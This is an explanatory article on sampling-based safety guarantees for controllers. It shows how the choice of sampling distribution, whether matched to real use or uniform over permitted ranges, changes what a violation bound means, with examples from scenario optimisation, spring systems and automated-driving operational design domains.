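# Choosing the probability distribution over operating conditions in sampling-based safety guarantees

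## What a sampling-based guarantee says, and where the distribution enters

A sampling-based safety guarantee is a bound on how often a controller will fail, obtained by testing the controller under randomly chosen operating conditions. The controller is the part of a machine that controls its actions, such as the software that adjusts a car's throttle to hold a set speed. The operating condition, written δ, is everything outside the controller that varies or the designer does not know. For the speed controller, it might include the load in the boot, the slope of the road, the wind and the behaviour of the car ahead.

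A worst-case bound, the older and stricter kind of guarantee, is a requirement that the controller must meet for every δ in a stated set, regardless of probability. Such bounds are often impractical to compute. Bai, Tempo and Fu, in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, point to several basic worst-case problems in control that are NP-hard, which in practice means that every known exact method can become impractically slow as the number of uncertain parameters grows. Random sampling avoids this difficulty by covering nearly all conditions instead of every one, but "nearly all" has no meaning until someone assigns probabilities to the conditions.

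The sampling distribution P supplies those probabilities. Write x for the design, meaning the list of numbers the engineer can adjust, and f(x, δ) ≤ 0 for the statement that design x meets its requirement under condition δ. The violation probability is then

V_P(x) = P{δ : f(x, δ) > 0},

the chance that a new condition drawn from P makes the controller break its requirement. Most of the literature drops the subscript and writes plain V. The subscript is worth keeping, because one and the same controller can have a very different violation probability under another P.

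### Designing on random scenarios

Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, explain the best-known way to turn samples into a design. The engineer draws N conditions independently from P, calls each one a scenario, and solves

minimise c(x) subject to f(x, δᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N,

where c(x) is whatever cost the engineer wants to keep low. This scenario program has N constraints where the worst-case problem usually has infinitely many, and ordinary software can solve it. It has to be convex, which for the constraints means that a blend of any two acceptable designs is acceptable as well. The theorem behind the method fixes how many scenarios are enough. Choose a tolerated violation probability ε and a small number β. If

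N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d),

with d the number of design variables, then with confidence at least 1−β the solution has V_P ≤ ε. That statement is the scenario guarantee.

For example, Campi and colleagues design a small compensator that cancels noise in a system with four imprecisely known coefficients. The design variables are two compensator gains and a ceiling on the variance of the output, so d = 3. With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, the rule gives 200 × (23.03 + 3), which rounds up to 5,206 scenarios. The solver found a design with a ceiling of 1.16. With confidence 1−10⁻¹⁰, the variance stays below 1.16 for all but at most 1% of the possible systems. The four coefficients depend on two parameters, and Campi and colleagues drew that pair uniformly from a square, so the 1% is a share of the square's area.

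A few thousand scenarios can support a claim about infinitely many untried conditions because very few of the scenarios shape the design. In a convex program with d variables, there are at most d scenarios whose individual removal would lower the achievable objective value. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (Calafiore, 2016) calls these the support constraints. The design satisfies the remaining scenarios even though they had no influence on it, so they work much like test cases. A design with V_P above ε would pass N−d independent test cases with probability at most (1−ε)^(N−d). Multiplying this bound by the number of ways to pick the d scenarios that determine the design gives a crude version of the theorem.

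The simple rule is also generous. Calafiore gives a version with d−1 in place of d, which brings the compensator example down to 5,006 scenarios. Both rules are convenient approximations to an exact condition,

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1−ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, summing over i = 0, …, d−1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. Solved numerically for the same ε, β and d, it asks for only 2,901. Newer bounds go further by waiting for the answer. In the versions that Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Scen-Opt*, built into a software toolbox, the engineer first solves the program, then counts the scenarios needed to reconstruct the solution, and reads off a value of ε from that count. A design that rests on fewer scenarios earns a tighter bound.

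### Testing a controller that already exists

Many controllers are not produced by solving a convex program, such as a neural network trained by trial and error or a design that a company has been selling for twenty years. For these, engineers can use a simpler tool, the zero-failure test. They run the fixed controller on N independent scenarios and, if none fails, conclude that V_P is at most ε.

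The reasoning takes two lines. If V_P were larger than ε, each scenario would pass with probability below 1−ε, and all N would pass with probability below (1−ε)^N. Choosing N so that this number is no greater than β gives

N ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1−ε)).

For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, the ratio is 13.816 / 0.01005, or about 1,375 scenarios. The test doesn't depend on convexity or the number of design variables, so it works for a controller of any complexity. The formula is the exact condition of the scenario program with d = 1. The test requires the controller to stay fixed. If an engineer sees a failure, adjusts the controller and reruns the same 1,375 scenarios, the count no longer applies because the scenarios have been used for design.

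Bai and colleagues tested whether a system stays stable when four uncertain parameters each vary between −½ and ½. With ε = 0.001 and β = 0.01, they needed 4,603 samples. They drew these uniformly from the box of possible parameter values and found the system stable at every one, so they concluded with 99% confidence that instability takes up at most 0.1% of the box. A classical worst-case method could have guaranteed stability only over a box 6.25 million times smaller in volume. However, the system loses stability wherever the first parameter equals exactly 0.01. These points have zero volume, so uniform sampling has zero probability of hitting them. If a manufacturing process happened to set that parameter to 0.01, every system it produced would violate the stability requirement.

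Design and testing can also be combined. Calafiore proposes solving the scenario program with fewer scenarios than the rule requires, testing the resulting design on fresh scenarios, and starting again if it fails on too many of them. If each attempt has only a 60% chance of yielding a good design and each check is perfect, the procedure finds a good design within 23 attempts with probability above 1−10⁻⁹. In the practical version, the fresh scenarios come from the same P as the first batch, so the test can expose an unlucky draw but not a badly chosen P.

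### What ε and β each cover

A sampling-based guarantee has one probability nested inside another, and the two are easy to confuse. The inner one, ε, limits the share of conditions, weighted by P, on which the finished controller may fail. If every trip a vehicle makes is a fresh draw from P, ε = 0.01 allows a failure on one trip in a hundred.

The outer probability, β, concerns the sampling. The N scenarios might by chance represent P poorly; Campi and colleagues mention the extreme case of drawing the same scenario N times. The true violation probability may then exceed ε without anyone noticing. β caps the chance of such a draw, so 1−β is the confidence in the bound, not the probability that the controller works.

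Reducing β takes far fewer additional scenarios than reducing ε. Under the simple rule, the number of scenarios grows with the logarithm of 1/β, so in the compensator example, lowering β from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ raises it from 5,206 to 9,811. Campi and colleagues treat values of β that small as zero for practical purposes. The number grows in proportion to 1/ε, so lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.001 with β at 10⁻¹⁰ raises it to 52,052, and no finite number of scenarios brings ε to zero. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, regard this as the main weakness of the approach for some safety-critical uses, since rare but serious violations always remain possible.

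A very small β can mislead readers. With a confidence of 1−10⁻²⁰, an unlucky sample from P is almost impossible, but P itself may still be a poor choice of distribution.

### The same rules for every P

Neither sample-size rule depends on the shape of P. The arguments above assume only that the scenarios are drawn independently from P and that the new condition on which the controller might fail also comes from P. Calafiore calls it remarkable that the scenario theorem holds for any distribution. Wooding and colleagues state their risk bound "for any probability measure", and Samari and colleagues use the usual term, distribution-free.

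This is a strength when the scenarios are field data. An engineer with 5,206 independent records of wind at a turbine site can apply the theorem without fitting a statistical model to the wind. The bound then holds for whatever process produced the records.

The "distribution-free" guarantee applies only to conditions drawn from P, not to whatever conditions turn up in use. The theorem uses P both to generate the scenarios and to measure the probability V_P of conditions on which the controller fails. Replacing P with another distribution leaves the required N unchanged, but V_P ≤ ε becomes a claim about the probability of failure under the new distribution. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) presents the scenario approach as an algorithm whose first step is "Fix a distribution".

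In practice, an analyst often chooses the distribution P. The theory requires independent scenarios, and Samari and colleagues observe that collecting them from a physical system takes a separate run for each, which is slow, costly and disruptive. They conclude that the method mainly suits simulators, and a simulator can generate random loads or weather only after someone has specified their distribution. Campi and colleagues allow P to represent either how likely the conditions are or how much importance the designer attaches to each of them. Both interpretations are legitimate for design, but under the second, ε is no longer an observable failure rate.

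Bai and colleagues show that, for a fixed controller and requirement, changing P alone can change the violation probability from 0 to 1. The conditions on which the controller fails form the bad set, which does not depend on P. The violation probability is 0 if P puts no probability on the bad set, and 1 if P puts no probability on the good conditions. They write that the probability of the bad set is meaningless without some reasoning behind the choice of P, and go on to ask which distributions would count as reasonable.

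Even an honest analyst who doesn't know where the bad set lies, and would never choose such an extreme distribution, can miss the bad set, for instance by sampling a parameter close to its nominal value when the failures sit at the edge of its range. Lagoa and Barmish (2002) discuss a milder form of the problem in *Distributionally Robust Monte Carlo Simulation*. They compare the bad set, in problems with many uncertain parameters, to a collection of icicles, thin spikes that reach deep into the set of possible conditions but fill very little of its volume. This is why worst-case analysis can look so pessimistic. Yet they concede that a sceptic could object, because a small volume means a small probability only if P is uniform or close to it.

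### A spring under two distributions

Lagoa and Barmish also give an example that can be checked by hand and doesn't rely on extreme distributions. A force pushes on a unit mass attached to a spring and a damper. The spring constant k, which measures stiffness, lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The damping is also uncertain, but it hardly matters when the force varies slowly. The quantity of interest is the gain, the displacement per unit of force, which is very close to 1/k at the low frequency they consider. The gain is about 5 for the softest spring (k = 0.2) and 1.25 for the stiffest (k = 0.8).

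If manufacturing is highly imprecise and we model k as uniform over its range, the mean gain is (1/0.6) × ln(0.8/0.2), or 2.31. If manufacturing is highly precise and we model k as normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.01, the mean gain is 2.00. The uniform model gives a higher mean because 1/k rises steeply as k decreases, and the uniform distribution includes many soft springs that are very unlikely under the normal one.

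The two distributions differ by 15% in the average, but they differ much more in how often they violate a requirement. If the gain must not exceed 4, k must be at least 0.25. Under the uniform distribution, k falls below 0.25 with probability 0.05/0.6, so 8.3% of draws violate the requirement. Under the normal distribution, 0.25 lies 25 standard deviations below the mean, so a violation almost never happens.

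Suppose two engineers each run a zero-failure test with 1,375 scenarios on this system. The one who samples uniformly should expect about 115 failures and will reject the design. The one who samples from the normal distribution will almost certainly see none, and may state with confidence 1−10⁻⁶ that V_P is at most 1%. Both engineers tested correctly, but for springs from different factories. If the springs come from the imprecise factory, the second engineer's guarantee does not apply to them. Measuring a few hundred springs would show which factory they came from. Lagoa and Barmish are concerned with the case where there are no measurements and the engineer knows only the limits 0.2 and 0.8. Worst-case analysis needs only those limits, but it gives a gain of about 5 and leads the engineer to reject the design even if the springs come from the precise factory.

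### Conditions of design and conditions of use

The conditions a system meets in operation follow their own distribution, the deployment distribution Q, and V_Q is the probability of a violation under Q. A safety argument ultimately requires a bound on V_Q, but a sampling-based guarantee bounds V_P. If the second engineer's springs do come from the imprecise factory, V_P is practically zero and V_Q is 8.3%.

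ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions under which an automated driving system is designed to operate safely. The target operational domain (TOD) is the set of real-world conditions the system may encounter where it is deployed, which may include conditions outside the ODD. For an argument about failure rates, the TOD must also specify how often each condition occurs, and those frequencies are Q.

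The ODD now matters to regulators. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under the draft rules, which the law firm Sidley summarised in March in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must describe the ODD by its geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and surrounding traffic. Such a description sets limits on the operating conditions but, like the limits 0.2 and 0.8 on the spring constant, does not specify how to distribute probability within them.

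In robot learning, domain randomization means training a controller in a simulator that redraws parameters such as friction or mass at random for every practice run. The ranges and probabilities for those draws are also a choice of P, but one made before the controller exists.

Four approaches to choosing P are common. One is to match real use, so that each condition appears among the samples about as often as it does in service. Another is to spread the samples evenly over the permitted range. Practitioners of domain randomization either make the simulator's ranges very wide or fit them to data from the real system. Some researchers look for bounds that hold across a class of distributions instead of relying on a single one.

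## The case for sampling conditions as often as they occur in use

One argument for making P as close to Q as the data allow is that passengers, insurers and regulators want to know how often the system will fail in service, and ε bounds that rate only when the scenarios come in the same proportions as real conditions. Suppose a company's driverless taxis make 10,000 trips a day, and a test has shown with high confidence that V_P is at most 0.1%. If P matches Q, the company should expect no more than about ten trips a day on which a taxi breaks its requirement. If P instead gives equal weight to every permitted type of weather, the 0.1% applies to an average over weather types, and nobody can convert it into failures per day without finding out how often each type occurs.

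Critics can also use data to check a P that is meant to match how often conditions occur in use. If an analyst makes 3% of the scenarios rainy nights, anyone with trip records can count the trips made on rainy nights and object that the figure should be 5%. Counting trips would not settle a dispute over whether drizzle and cloudbursts should get equal weight regardless of how often each occurs.

### Operational profiles and exposure

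The idea has a long history in software engineering. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, set out a systematic way to determine an operational profile, a numerical description of how people will use a system. Slides by Musa (1999) give part of the profile of a telephone system, in which an answered voice call to a customer without a pager has probability 0.18, an unanswered one 0.17 and a fax call 0.15. A tester can estimate the failure rate per call in service by drawing calls with the profile's probabilities and counting the failures. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes such testing as established practice for conventional software, supported by industry standards, but still at an early stage for components that learn from data.

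Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, carry the operational profile over to automated vehicles. Their basic measure is the probability of failure on a scenario drawn at random from real operation, which is V_Q. If we divide the conditions into groups, then

V_Q = q₁V₁ + q₂V₂ + … + qₙVₙ,

where qᵢ is the share of operation that falls in group i and Vᵢ is the failure probability within that group. A team is free to test every group equally often, but it still needs the shares qᵢ to combine the results into a failure rate. The frequencies are therefore necessary even for engineers who prefer not to sample by them.

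Road safety researchers face the same problem under the name of exposure. A crash count means little until someone divides it by the amount of driving, usually in miles. Zhao and colleagues point out that driving test miles on real roads amounts to random sampling from the operational profile, since conditions occur in their natural proportions without anyone having to specify them. But safe vehicles crash so rarely that a convincing demonstration takes millions or even billions of miles. An explicit Q makes it possible to do some of that driving in a simulator, and the result is still meaningful as a failure rate to the extent that the simulator and Q are accurate.

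Exposure data can also be used to convert a failure rate per scenario into a failure rate per hour. De Gelder, Hof and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment*, found 289 cut-ins in 63 hours of recorded driving, or about 4.6 an hour. In a cut-in, another vehicle changes lanes and ends up directly in front of the car. A controller that breaks its requirement on 0.1% of cut-ins will do so about once in 218 hours of similar driving. A regulator can compare that figure with a human driver's record, provided the human drove in similar conditions.

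Sampling from Q also helps direct repairs, because it favours the faults that users will meet most often. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which the engineer E. Adams found that more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation on average. A team could fix hundreds of such faults and barely change the failure rate.

### What the standards supply

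An engineer writing down Q for a vehicle might start with the standards for describing an ODD, such as PAS 1883 from the British Standards Institution. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020) divides operating conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as traffic, and subdivides each. Its sample ODD is a checklist with entries such as "yes" for motorways and "no" for minor roads. Another example, from a trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, allows wind up to 15 m/s and rain up to 10 mm/h. Neither example includes how often conditions occur, so the engineer can't tell whether 9 mm/h of rain falls in the park every week or once a year.

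BSI withdrew that specification in March 2025 and turned PAS 1883 into a guide to applying ISO 34503, the international standard that grew out of it (BSI's *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503 2023 guide* (2025)). The international standard is similar. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), a draft, allows attributes to depend on one another, as when a vehicle may drive at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. Such a rule changes which combinations are permitted but does not specify how often they occur. Zhao and colleagues describe an ODD as an operational profile without the distribution.

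The TOD comes closer because it describes where the vehicle will drive, but its usual definition, as in FAME's glossary entry *Target operational domain (TOD)* (2024), doesn't include frequencies either. A company could launch the same taxi with the same ODD in two cities, one with rain on 5% of trips and the other with rain on 30%. Both cities would have the same list of conditions, but the failure rate could be several times higher in one than in the other.

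Recorded data could supply both the set and the frequencies. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, use them for the set alone. They treat each recorded state as an anchor point and surround it with a bell-shaped function αᵢ, which equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine these into one score for any condition x,

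α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x)),

and count x as part of the ODD if the score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, they use records held back from the construction and choose what share of genuine conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake.

Christensen and colleagues tried this on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using 622,110 recorded states for vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for horizontal ones. The true ODD was known, so they could check the results on a million new points for each part. More than 99% of the points that the method accepted belonged to the ODD. However, with the threshold set to exclude 10% of genuine records, it accepted only 59% of the points in the ODD for vertical manoeuvres and 46% for horizontal ones, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the permitted region. The method excluded gaps in the data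 much better than a convex hull, the smallest convex shape that encloses all the points. Of the conditions from a deliberately excluded region, the hull wrongly accepted 54.7% and the new method 4.2%.

This work gives an engineer a better boundary for the operating conditions but does not provide the probability distribution P over them. Christensen and colleagues merge repeated observations of the same state before they build the region, so a state that aircraft visit a thousand times affects the region no more than one they visit once. They also warn that the region shows where data exist, which may include unsafe conditions.

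### From a taxonomy to a distribution

The first task is to choose the factors, because a full taxonomy has far too many and only some affect whether the controller fails. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, select theirs by working backwards from hazards. In their example of a self-parking car that might hit a pedestrian, they trace the hazard back to a failure to detect an obstacle, then to the conditions that make detection harder, such as rain, fog, poor lighting, a low sun and high speed. A factor that an analyst leaves out still varies on the road, but the simulator keeps it at a default value, so the guarantee covers only that value.

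Next, the analyst decides which factors to divide into levels and which to keep continuous. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two levels each of weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed, which makes 2⁵ = 32 combinations, or cells. Ten factors with three levels each would make 59,049. Levels suit factors like road type, but distances and timings are better left continuous, since a half-second difference can determine whether two cars collide. A practical model uses both, with cells for the setting and continuous parameters for the events within it.

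The third step is to state how the factors depend on each other. Suppose 30% of a taxi company's trips take place at night, and it rains on 8% of day trips and 16% of night trips. Rainy nights then make up 0.3 × 0.16 = 4.8% of trips. Rain falls on 0.7 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 10.4% of all trips. An analyst who had only the totals and assumed that rain and darkness were independent would put rainy nights at 0.3 × 0.104 ≈ 3.1% of trips.

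| Cell | Actual share of trips | Share assuming independence |
|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 64.4% | 62.7% |
| Rainy day | 5.6% | 7.3% |
| Dry night | 25.2% | 26.9% |
| Rainy night | 4.8% | 3.1% |

Both columns have the right amounts of rain and darkness, so checking each factor on its own would reveal no error. But suppose the taxi fails on one in five rainy night trips and on no other trips. Its true failure rate is 0.96%, but the independent model gives 0.62%. If the maximum allowed rate is 0.8%, the analyst will tend to approve a taxi that does not meet the requirement.

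Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe dependence with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow from one factor to another means that the second factor's probabilities depend on the first. They draw arrows from road type to weather, from road type to speed and from time of day to traffic. Eight probabilities then determine all 32 cells, whereas a table without this structure would need 31. For instance, clear weather on a highway by day, in light traffic at over 50 km/h, has probability 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.70, or 13.3%.

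Every missing arrow is also an assumption. The paper's example has no connection between time of day and weather, so it would reproduce the 3.1% error if rain were more common at night. The numbers need checking too. The paper's illustrative table makes heavy traffic more likely at night (50%) than by day (35%), although the paper says elsewhere that traffic is usually lighter at night. The mismatch does no harm in a demonstration, but in a real application an analyst should compare such a table with traffic counts.

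Estimating the frequencies usually takes several sources. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues mention earlier work that combined maps, weather services, traffic counters and accident databases. Each measures something slightly different from what the analyst needs. A weather archive, for example, records how often it rains, not how often the vehicle drives in rain. If night lasts twelve hours, a weather station in the taxi example would record rain 12% of the time, compared with 10.4% of trips, because it gives quiet hours the same weight as busy ones. Weighting each hour's weather by that hour's traffic corrects this. The scale of measurement also matters. BSI's 2020 specification requires users to state the period and area over which they average rainfall, and notes that the rain at the vehicle's exact position may be much heavier than the average. Driving logs avoid both problems because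 they record all the factors together at the vehicle, but they cover only the routes and seasons in which someone drove.

### Fitting continuous parameters to recorded driving

Cells do not specify how hard the car in front brakes or how closely another one cuts in. The simplest approach is to assume a shape, such as part of a sine curve for a braking car's speed, and fit a few parameters to it. De Gelder and colleagues wanted to avoid assuming a shape. Their data came from 20 drivers who followed a prescribed route, mostly on highways, in a car with three radars and a camera. Besides the cut-ins, the recordings contained 1,150 cases of a leading vehicle slowing down.

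They described each braking case with 53 numbers, namely the leader's acceleration at 50 moments, its initial speed, the initial time gap between the cars and the duration. Nobody can estimate a joint distribution over 53 dimensions from about a thousand examples, so they first reduced the number with a singular value decomposition. This standard calculation finds the patterns in which the cases differ from their average, in order of how much variation each pattern explains. Each case is then approximately

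x ≈ average + w₁ × pattern 1 + w₂ × pattern 2 + … + w_d × pattern d,

and the weights w₁ to w_d replace the original numbers. Four patterns explained 90.4% of the variation in braking. For cut-ins, which started with 103 numbers, de Gelder and colleagues settled on three patterns, which explained 84.5%.

De Gelder and colleagues then estimated the distribution of the weights by kernel density estimation, which places a bell curve on every recorded case and averages the curves. Drawing a new scenario means picking a recorded case at random, adding normally distributed noise to its weights and converting them back into speeds and times. The width of the bell curves controls how far new scenarios stray from the recorded ones. They chose the width that best predicted each case from all the others.

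To test the method, they fitted it to 80% of the cases, generated 10,000 new scenarios and compared these with the remaining 20%. Their score measures the distance between the two sets and adds a penalty if the new scenarios resemble the fitted cases more than the unseen ones, so lower is better. For braking, the method scored 0.84. Reusing recorded cases scored 0.97, replacing the kernel estimate with a normal distribution scored 1.00, and models with a fixed curve shape scored between 2.31 and 4.76. The description of the scenario therefore mattered more than the type of distribution. For cut-ins, every version based on the decomposition scored between 1.28 and 1.33, and the best one treated the three weights as independent. With only 231 cut-ins to fit, the data were probably too few for a more flexible model to do better. The comparison favours the decomposition somewhat, since the score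 weights the 53 numbers in the same way as the decomposition does.

Representing all the data with four patterns also smooths out sudden changes in acceleration, which could hide failures in a controller that reacts badly to jerky driving.

An analyst who combines cells with continuous parameters will often need to fix one of the parameters, for instance to draw braking scenarios that all start at 80 km/h. De Gelder, Cator and colleagues (2021) provide a method for this in *Constrained Sampling from a Kernel Density Estimator to Generate Scenarios*. Their method gives more weight to the recorded cases closest to the required value.

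### Removing the impossible and drawing the sample

A fitted distribution will produce some impossible conditions. The noise in a kernel estimate is unbounded, so an occasional draw may have a negative time gap, and a table of cells may give some probability to snow on a hot afternoon. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, 2025) write the ISO taxonomy in a programming language that can reject invalid combinations automatically. One of their rules requires lanes wider than 2.6 metres if the ODD includes trucks. They note that the same format could hold probabilities, but they do not explore this.

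After deleting combinations, the analyst must rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. This is harmless if the deleted combinations are impossible, but deleting conditions that are rare or outside the ODD changes what ε means. If the taxi company bans rainy night trips, dry night trips rise from 25.2% of all trips to 26.5% of permitted trips, and the guarantee no longer covers a trip that starts dry and ends in a downpour. This is why the ISO draft calls for tests across the ODD boundary and outside it.

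To generate each scenario, the computer draws a cell according to its frequency and then draws the continuous parameters from that cell's distribution. A zero-failure test with 1,375 scenarios would include about 66 rainy nights under the correct frequencies, but only about 43 if the frequencies were calculated by assuming that rain and night are independent.

Such a sample consists mostly of ordinary conditions. With 3,200 scenarios in the 32-cell example, about 426 would fall in the clear daytime highway cell described above, and only 29 in fast urban driving at night, in bad weather and heavy traffic. An equal split would give each cell 100. Zhao and colleagues show that neither allocation is always better at finding faults. If a single fault affects only one of n cells, sampling by use finds it sooner than equal testing if that cell accounts for more than 1/n of operation, and later if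 it accounts for less. Their result concerns debugging, but estimating a failure rate from an equal split still requires the frequencies from Q.

### Other road users

People are harder to sample than weather because they react to the controller. The simplest way to include them is to replay recorded traffic around the new controller. Each replayed driver is realistic but follows a fixed path. If the controller brakes harder than the human driver did in the recording, a real driver behind would brake too, but the replayed car carries on and hits it. The test then records a crash that would probably not have happened. De Gelder and colleagues add that replay contributes no variety beyond the recordings, so covering the full range of behaviour would take an unrealistic amount of data.

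Fitted models such as de Gelder and colleagues' supply the variety, but they set the other vehicle's whole path in advance. The researchers consider this acceptable when the vehicle ahead brakes or another vehicle cuts in. It works less well at a merge, where two drivers watch each other and one gives way.

For those situations, they suggest using a driver model, a set of rules that determines how a simulated driver responds to the surrounding traffic. The analyst samples the model's parameters, such as the driver's reaction time or preferred gap, and the driver's path results from the interaction with traffic. This also keeps the scenario theorem applicable. The theorem requires δ to have the same distribution for every design x. A reacting driver's path changes with the controller, so it doesn't meet this requirement, but the driver's parameters and any random choices the model makes can.

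The parameters need their own distribution, which may vary between cells, since many people leave larger gaps in rain. Recordings can supply it for traffic among human drivers, but they cannot show how people will treat a driverless car. If drivers discover that the car always gives way, they may start to cut in more closely, in which case launching the service will have changed Q.

### Rare conditions, new places and cell boundaries

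The main practical objection is that Q is hardest to estimate for the conditions that worry engineers most. Suppose a company has logged 1,000 independent trips without meeting dense fog at dusk on a rural road. By the same arithmetic as in the zero-failure test, it can be 95% confident that this condition occurs on no more than about 0.3% of trips. If the guarantee limits failures to ε = 0.1% of trips, a controller that always fails in such fog could fail at three times the allowed rate. An analyst who had copied the observed frequencies would never have sampled the condition.

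Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues deal with sparse counts by combining them with prior knowledge. If an analyst expects a cell to have frequency y and considers that belief worth n₀ observations, then after seeing the cell k times in n trips the estimate becomes

(n₀y + k) / (n₀ + n).

If y = 0.1%, k = 0 and n = 1,000 for the fog, the estimate is about one trip in 200,000 with n₀ = 5 and about one in 51,000 with n₀ = 20. The cell no longer has zero probability, but its estimated frequency varies fourfold with the analyst's choice of n₀. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore report results for a range of n₀. They also measure how closely a set of test scenarios matches the estimated TOD.

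The objection is weaker when a condition is rare but well documented. Decades of weather records may show quite precisely how often fog occurs at dusk, even if the company's own cars have never met it. Testers can then simulate more fog than really occurs and reduce its weight in the final calculation. They can't do this for behaviour that nobody has recorded. De Gelder and colleagues acknowledge that their method generates variations on its data, so if the data contain no emergency braking or reckless cut-ins, the scenarios probably won't either. This limitation is serious because the data cover only 63 hours of driving.

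A company entering a new city faces the problem for every condition. Maps, weather archives and traffic counts usually exist, but information about local driving habits has to come from elsewhere. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest asking experts to turn statements such as "most trips are on highways by day" into probabilities, or into ranges if they are unsure. When there is no credible information, they assign every cell the same probability, without trying to match use.

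Operation gradually supplies the missing data on how often each condition occurs. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) proposes counting the conditions that every vehicle in a fleet encounters and adding them to one central profile, which would follow changes in use much faster than a single vehicle's records could. The earliest trips still depend on frequencies taken from other sources, so a cautious company might first open the service only in the conditions it has data for.

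The last objection is that someone has to decide where one cell ends and the next begins. BSI's 2020 specification suggests five bands of rain, with heavy rain at 7.6 to 50 mm/h, and lets users choose others. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use three bands and count anything above 7.7 mm/h as heavy. They class 55 km/h as medium speed, but the 32-cell example puts it in the faster of two bands.

These choices would not matter if the analyst knew the distribution inside each cell, because the formula for V_Q gives the same total however we divide the conditions. The error comes from guessing that distribution. An even spread over BSI's heavy band has a mean of 28.8 mm/h, although most heavy rain is likely to fall near the lower end, so the test would be much wetter than the city. With enough measurements, the analyst can avoid the problem by keeping rainfall continuous. Otherwise, the analyst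 can repeat the calculation with different boundaries and see how much the answer changes. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also adjust their boundaries to simulation results, using an algorithm that searches for the values at which the system stops being safe. These boundaries suit one version of the controller, and a software update may shift them.

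## The case for uniform sampling as coverage, and its dependence on the choice of variables

Matching P to real use takes data, and engineers often have to test a machine before anyone has used it. They may know the limits of each operating condition from a specification or from physics, but not how often each value will occur. Sometimes no single set of frequencies fits all users. For example, a company may sell the same brake controller for delivery vans in Finland and taxis in Spain, where winters are much milder. In such cases, many engineers sample uniformly, so that equal-sized parts of the permitted range are equally likely to supply a scenario.

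They can do this without claiming that all conditions are equally common, because Campi and colleagues allow P to express importance instead of likelihood. An engineer can decide that every part of the range deserves the same attention, and V_P is then the share of the range on which the controller fails. Calafiore and Dabbene, in *Average and Worst-Case Techniques in Convex Optimization with Stochastic Uncertainty*, describe it as the volume of the "bad" parameters. In their example, the coefficients of some linear equations depend on three uncertain numbers, each between −1 and 1, and they look for a solution whose error stays below a ceiling. With 386 scenarios, the theory guaranteed with 99.9% confidence that the error would exceed the ceiling on at most 10% of the cube of possible values. They then estimated the share from a very large follow-up sample at about 0.5%. Both figures are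 shares of the cube's volume, so they would be the same even if the three numbers almost always stayed close to zero in practice.

The coverage reading has practical advantages. Two teams with the same specification will use the same P, without having to agree on how often conditions such as rain occur. Uniform sampling also makes it harder to hide a weakness. An analyst who chooses P to match how the system is used can lower V_P by arguing that a troublesome condition is rare, even if one customer meets it every day. If a controller fails on a tenth of its rated temperature range, uniform sampling over temperature gives V_P = 10%, wherever that tenth lies.

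Under uniform sampling, however, ε no longer limits the failure rate in use. A controller rated from −40 to 60 °C that fails only between 20 and 21 °C fails on 1% of its range, but in a warehouse kept at 20.5 °C it would always fail. The engineer can also choose unequal weights, for example by sampling high speeds more densely because crashes at high speed do more harm. The scenario theorem still holds for that P, but interpreting ε then requires knowing the weights.

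Even the coverage uniform sampling provides is only approximate. If 1,375 independent uniform draws fall on a range divided into 1,000 equal cells, about 253 cells will contain no draws. A regular grid would leave fewer gaps, but its points are not independent draws, so the sample-size rules would no longer apply.

### Two theorems in favour of the uniform distribution

Bai and colleagues asked which distributions count as reasonable and proved two theorems that favour the uniform one. In both, they scaled each uncertain parameter to run from −½ to ½, so the box of possible values has volume 1.

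One theorem concerns measuring the bad set, B. Suppose the analyst knows the volume of B but not its location, so that every set B′ of the same volume is a candidate. A sampling distribution P₁ will give some candidates a higher probability than others. The theorem states that

sup over P₁ of [inf over B′ of P₁(B′)] = vol(B) = inf over P₁ of [sup over B′ of P₁(B′)],

where "inf" and "sup" stand for the lowest and highest values, or the limits they approach. The left side is the best underestimate of the volume that any distribution can promise, and the right side is the best overestimate. The uniform distribution achieves both, because it gives every candidate a probability equal to its volume.

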